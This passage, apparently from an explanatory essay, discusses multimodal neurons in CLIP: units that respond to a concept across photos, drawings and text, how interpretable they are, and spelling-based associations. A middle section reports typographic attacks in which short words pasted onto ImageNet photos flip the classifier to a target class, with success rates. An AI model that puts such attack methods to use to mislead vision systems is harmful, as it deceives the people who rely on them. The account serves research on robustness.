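*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text, trained to match images with their captions. In one version of CLIP, unit 244, near the end of the image network, responded to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man and spiders, and to pictures of the word "spider". For comparison, the paper shows a unit from InceptionV1 that responded to human faces but not significantly to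 drawings of faces or to text. A face unit in an ordinary classifier may therefore respond mainly to photographs, although one unit is little evidence.

The captions probably explain much of the difference. A photograph of Spider-Man and a page from a comic can have similar captions, so training favours a common response to both. In Achille and Soatto's terms, captions replace class labels as the task and change which properties count as nuisances. Whether an image is a photograph or a drawing is still not a pure nuisance, because a caption can mention it. Other CLIP units respond to styles of art, so the layer keeps some of the information that the Spider-Man unit discards.

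Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer and considered 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. Not every subject had its own unit. OpenAI reported finding none for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise the city in photographs.

The researchers looked more closely at one unit, the one for Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. The researchers note that this method measures precision, not recall, so it does not show how many pictures of Trump the unit missed.

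Goh and colleagues compare these units to topics, which changes what counts as an error. A unit's weaker response to Pence is a false alarm if the unit is meant to detect Trump, but it may be correct if the unit detects a topic. Likewise, a response to the word "spider" may be correct because the word belongs to the topic, even though it is not an animal.

The difference matters in practice when a classifier has to name the object in a picture. The researchers added short text at eight fixed places in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class.

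| Added text | Target class | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These errors show that a response can extend beyond appearance without distinguishing a thing from its name. People can read "trash" on a photograph of a dog and still see a dog. CLIP also had units for letter patterns, so it probably had some information that the picture contained text, but the classifier did not use it well enough to avoid the error. The results do not show how much each unit contributed. The researchers chose some of the texts by looking for units that responded to them, but the same text may also have affected many other units.

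Some connections between words and pictures were also superficial. One unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings but little else in common. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a unit may start from a superficial overlap and then extend to other images of each subject. A unit that responds to both photographs and text may group them by spelling as well as by meaning. The researchers also found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

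Direct evidence that such units affect a model's output comes from a different type of network. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) examined language models trained only on text and then given images. Some units responded to particular image content, and changing their activations could remove the corresponding concept from the model's caption. Units can therefore respond to both pictures and words without the whole model being trained on both together.

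Recognising a subject in several forms is also different from representing how subjects relate to one another. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on a later book by Buckner, cites tests that Lewis, Nayak and colleagues ran on an early CLIP model. The model was more than 92% accurate on descriptions such as "red cube". On combinations outside its training set, accuracy fell to 31.4% for descriptions of two objects, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and to 0% for relations such as "cube behind cylinder". Newer models may do much better.
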